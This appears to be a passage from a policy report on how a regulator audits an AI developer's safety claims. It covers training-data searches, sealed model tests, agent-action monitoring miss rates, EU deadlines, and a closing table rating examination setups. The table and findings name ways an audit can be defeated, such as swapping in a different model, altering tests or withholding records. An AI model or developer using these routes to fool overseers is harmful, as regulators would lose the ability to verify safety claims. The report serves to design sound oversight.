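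The copy contains the 240,000 articles that the publisher's catalog lists under chemistry, plus 3,000 drawn at random from the rest. The agency gets the catalog from the publisher, so it can check that every listed article arrived. Two named examiners search the copy on a machine with no network connection, and the agency destroys it after 30 days. They find no method for making a nerve agent. That result covers every article listed under chemistry. For the remaining 2.76 million, finding none in the sample of 3,000 means only that probably fewer than about 0.1 percent contain one. That could still be more than 2,700 articles, so the report has to state how little the examiners know about the articles outside the copy.

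The developer had an honest reason to refuse, but the dispute still took 15 days of agency staff time and added two weeks. The examination now takes 16 weeks, or 112 days, which is about as long as the gap between major models. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate of 110 days for that gap. Slower procedures would be useless for this purpose. Tech Policy Press' *Time to Deliver* describes European rules for researchers who want data from large online platforms, under which regulators have 80 working days to check an application and formulate the request. A platform's request for changes can add up to 30 days.

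If the developer had ignored the reviewer, the agency could have fined it and reported the claim as unverified. The European Commission can also order urgent interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, but only if there is a risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the law. One missing set of journal articles probably wouldn't justify such measures.

### Findings and reply

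The search of the other 63 datasets finds nine web pages with a method for making a listed nerve agent, so the developer didn't remove every such document. To test the search, the examiners had added 200 marked documents of the same kind to the copy in the data room, and the search finds 180 of them. At that rate, it has probably missed about one real page. That estimate is too high if the real pages are easier to find than the marked documents, and too low if they are harder.

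In the sealed test, the model gives harmful answers to 11 of the 500 safety prompts, or 2.2 percent, compared with the 2 percent the developer reported. The sealed model refuses 41 of the 1,000 everyday prompts, and the public product refuses 46. The public product's true refusal rate could be anywhere from about 1.3 percentage points lower to 2.3 points higher than the sealed model's. The examiners therefore report that they found no sign that the public product runs a different model, but that they could have missed one that behaves almost the same.

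Brundage and colleagues want audits to make clear what readers have to assume to trust the conclusions, so the report lists the assumptions next to each finding. Readers have to trust the chip maker and the data center's guards to accept the result of the sealed test. The monitoring result depends on the approval server's log being nearly complete.

The developer then gets 21 days to reply, the shortest period the European Commission may give a provider to answer preliminary findings before a fine. The Commission's rules also limit the reply to 50 pages, not counting annexes, and let it ignore anything that arrives late.

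The developer argues that 20 of the 45 missed actions came from agents in a practice environment, where they could do no damage. Without the sample's 200 practice actions, the miss rate would be 25 out of 2,800, or 0.9 percent, with an interval of about 0.5 to 1.2 percent, which would neither support nor refute the claim. The agency keeps its finding because the definition both sides agreed on before the sampling included practice environments, but it also publishes the developer's figures. Without that early agreement, the two sides could have argued about the definition for months.

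### The four arrangements compared

The ratings below are judgments, not measurements. A controlled environment means a secure data room or a sealed computing environment.

| Risk | On-site examination | Remote examination | Controlled environment | Custody transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution of a model or file | Medium: examiners can watch staff load a file but can't see where their questions go | High: examiners see only what the connection returns | Low for a sealed test, which can prove which file ran; medium for a data room | Low after the handover, but customers may get a different version |
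| Withheld records | Medium: interviews and independent indexes can expose gaps | High, unless examiners have their own account and a separate index | High: the room holds only what the developer supplied | High: the copy holds only what the developer sent |
| Altered tests | Medium: staff run the machines, but examiners can watch and repeat tests | High: the developer can change settings or answers unseen | Low if a neutral party runs the machine | Very low once the agency has installed the model |
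| Leaks | Low for weights; the developer may see the test questions | Low for weights; the developer may see the test questions | Low to medium, depending on the checks on what leaves | High: thieves have a second full copy to aim at |
| Delay | Days, once guards can confirm who the examiners are | Hours or days, once a connection exists | Weeks the first time, for vetting and code approval | Weeks for chips and installation, and more work for each new version |
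| Dependence on the developer | High for computers and explanations | High for the connection and everything behind it | Medium: the developer supplies the artifacts and approves the code | Low for repeat tests; high for new versions and engineering help |
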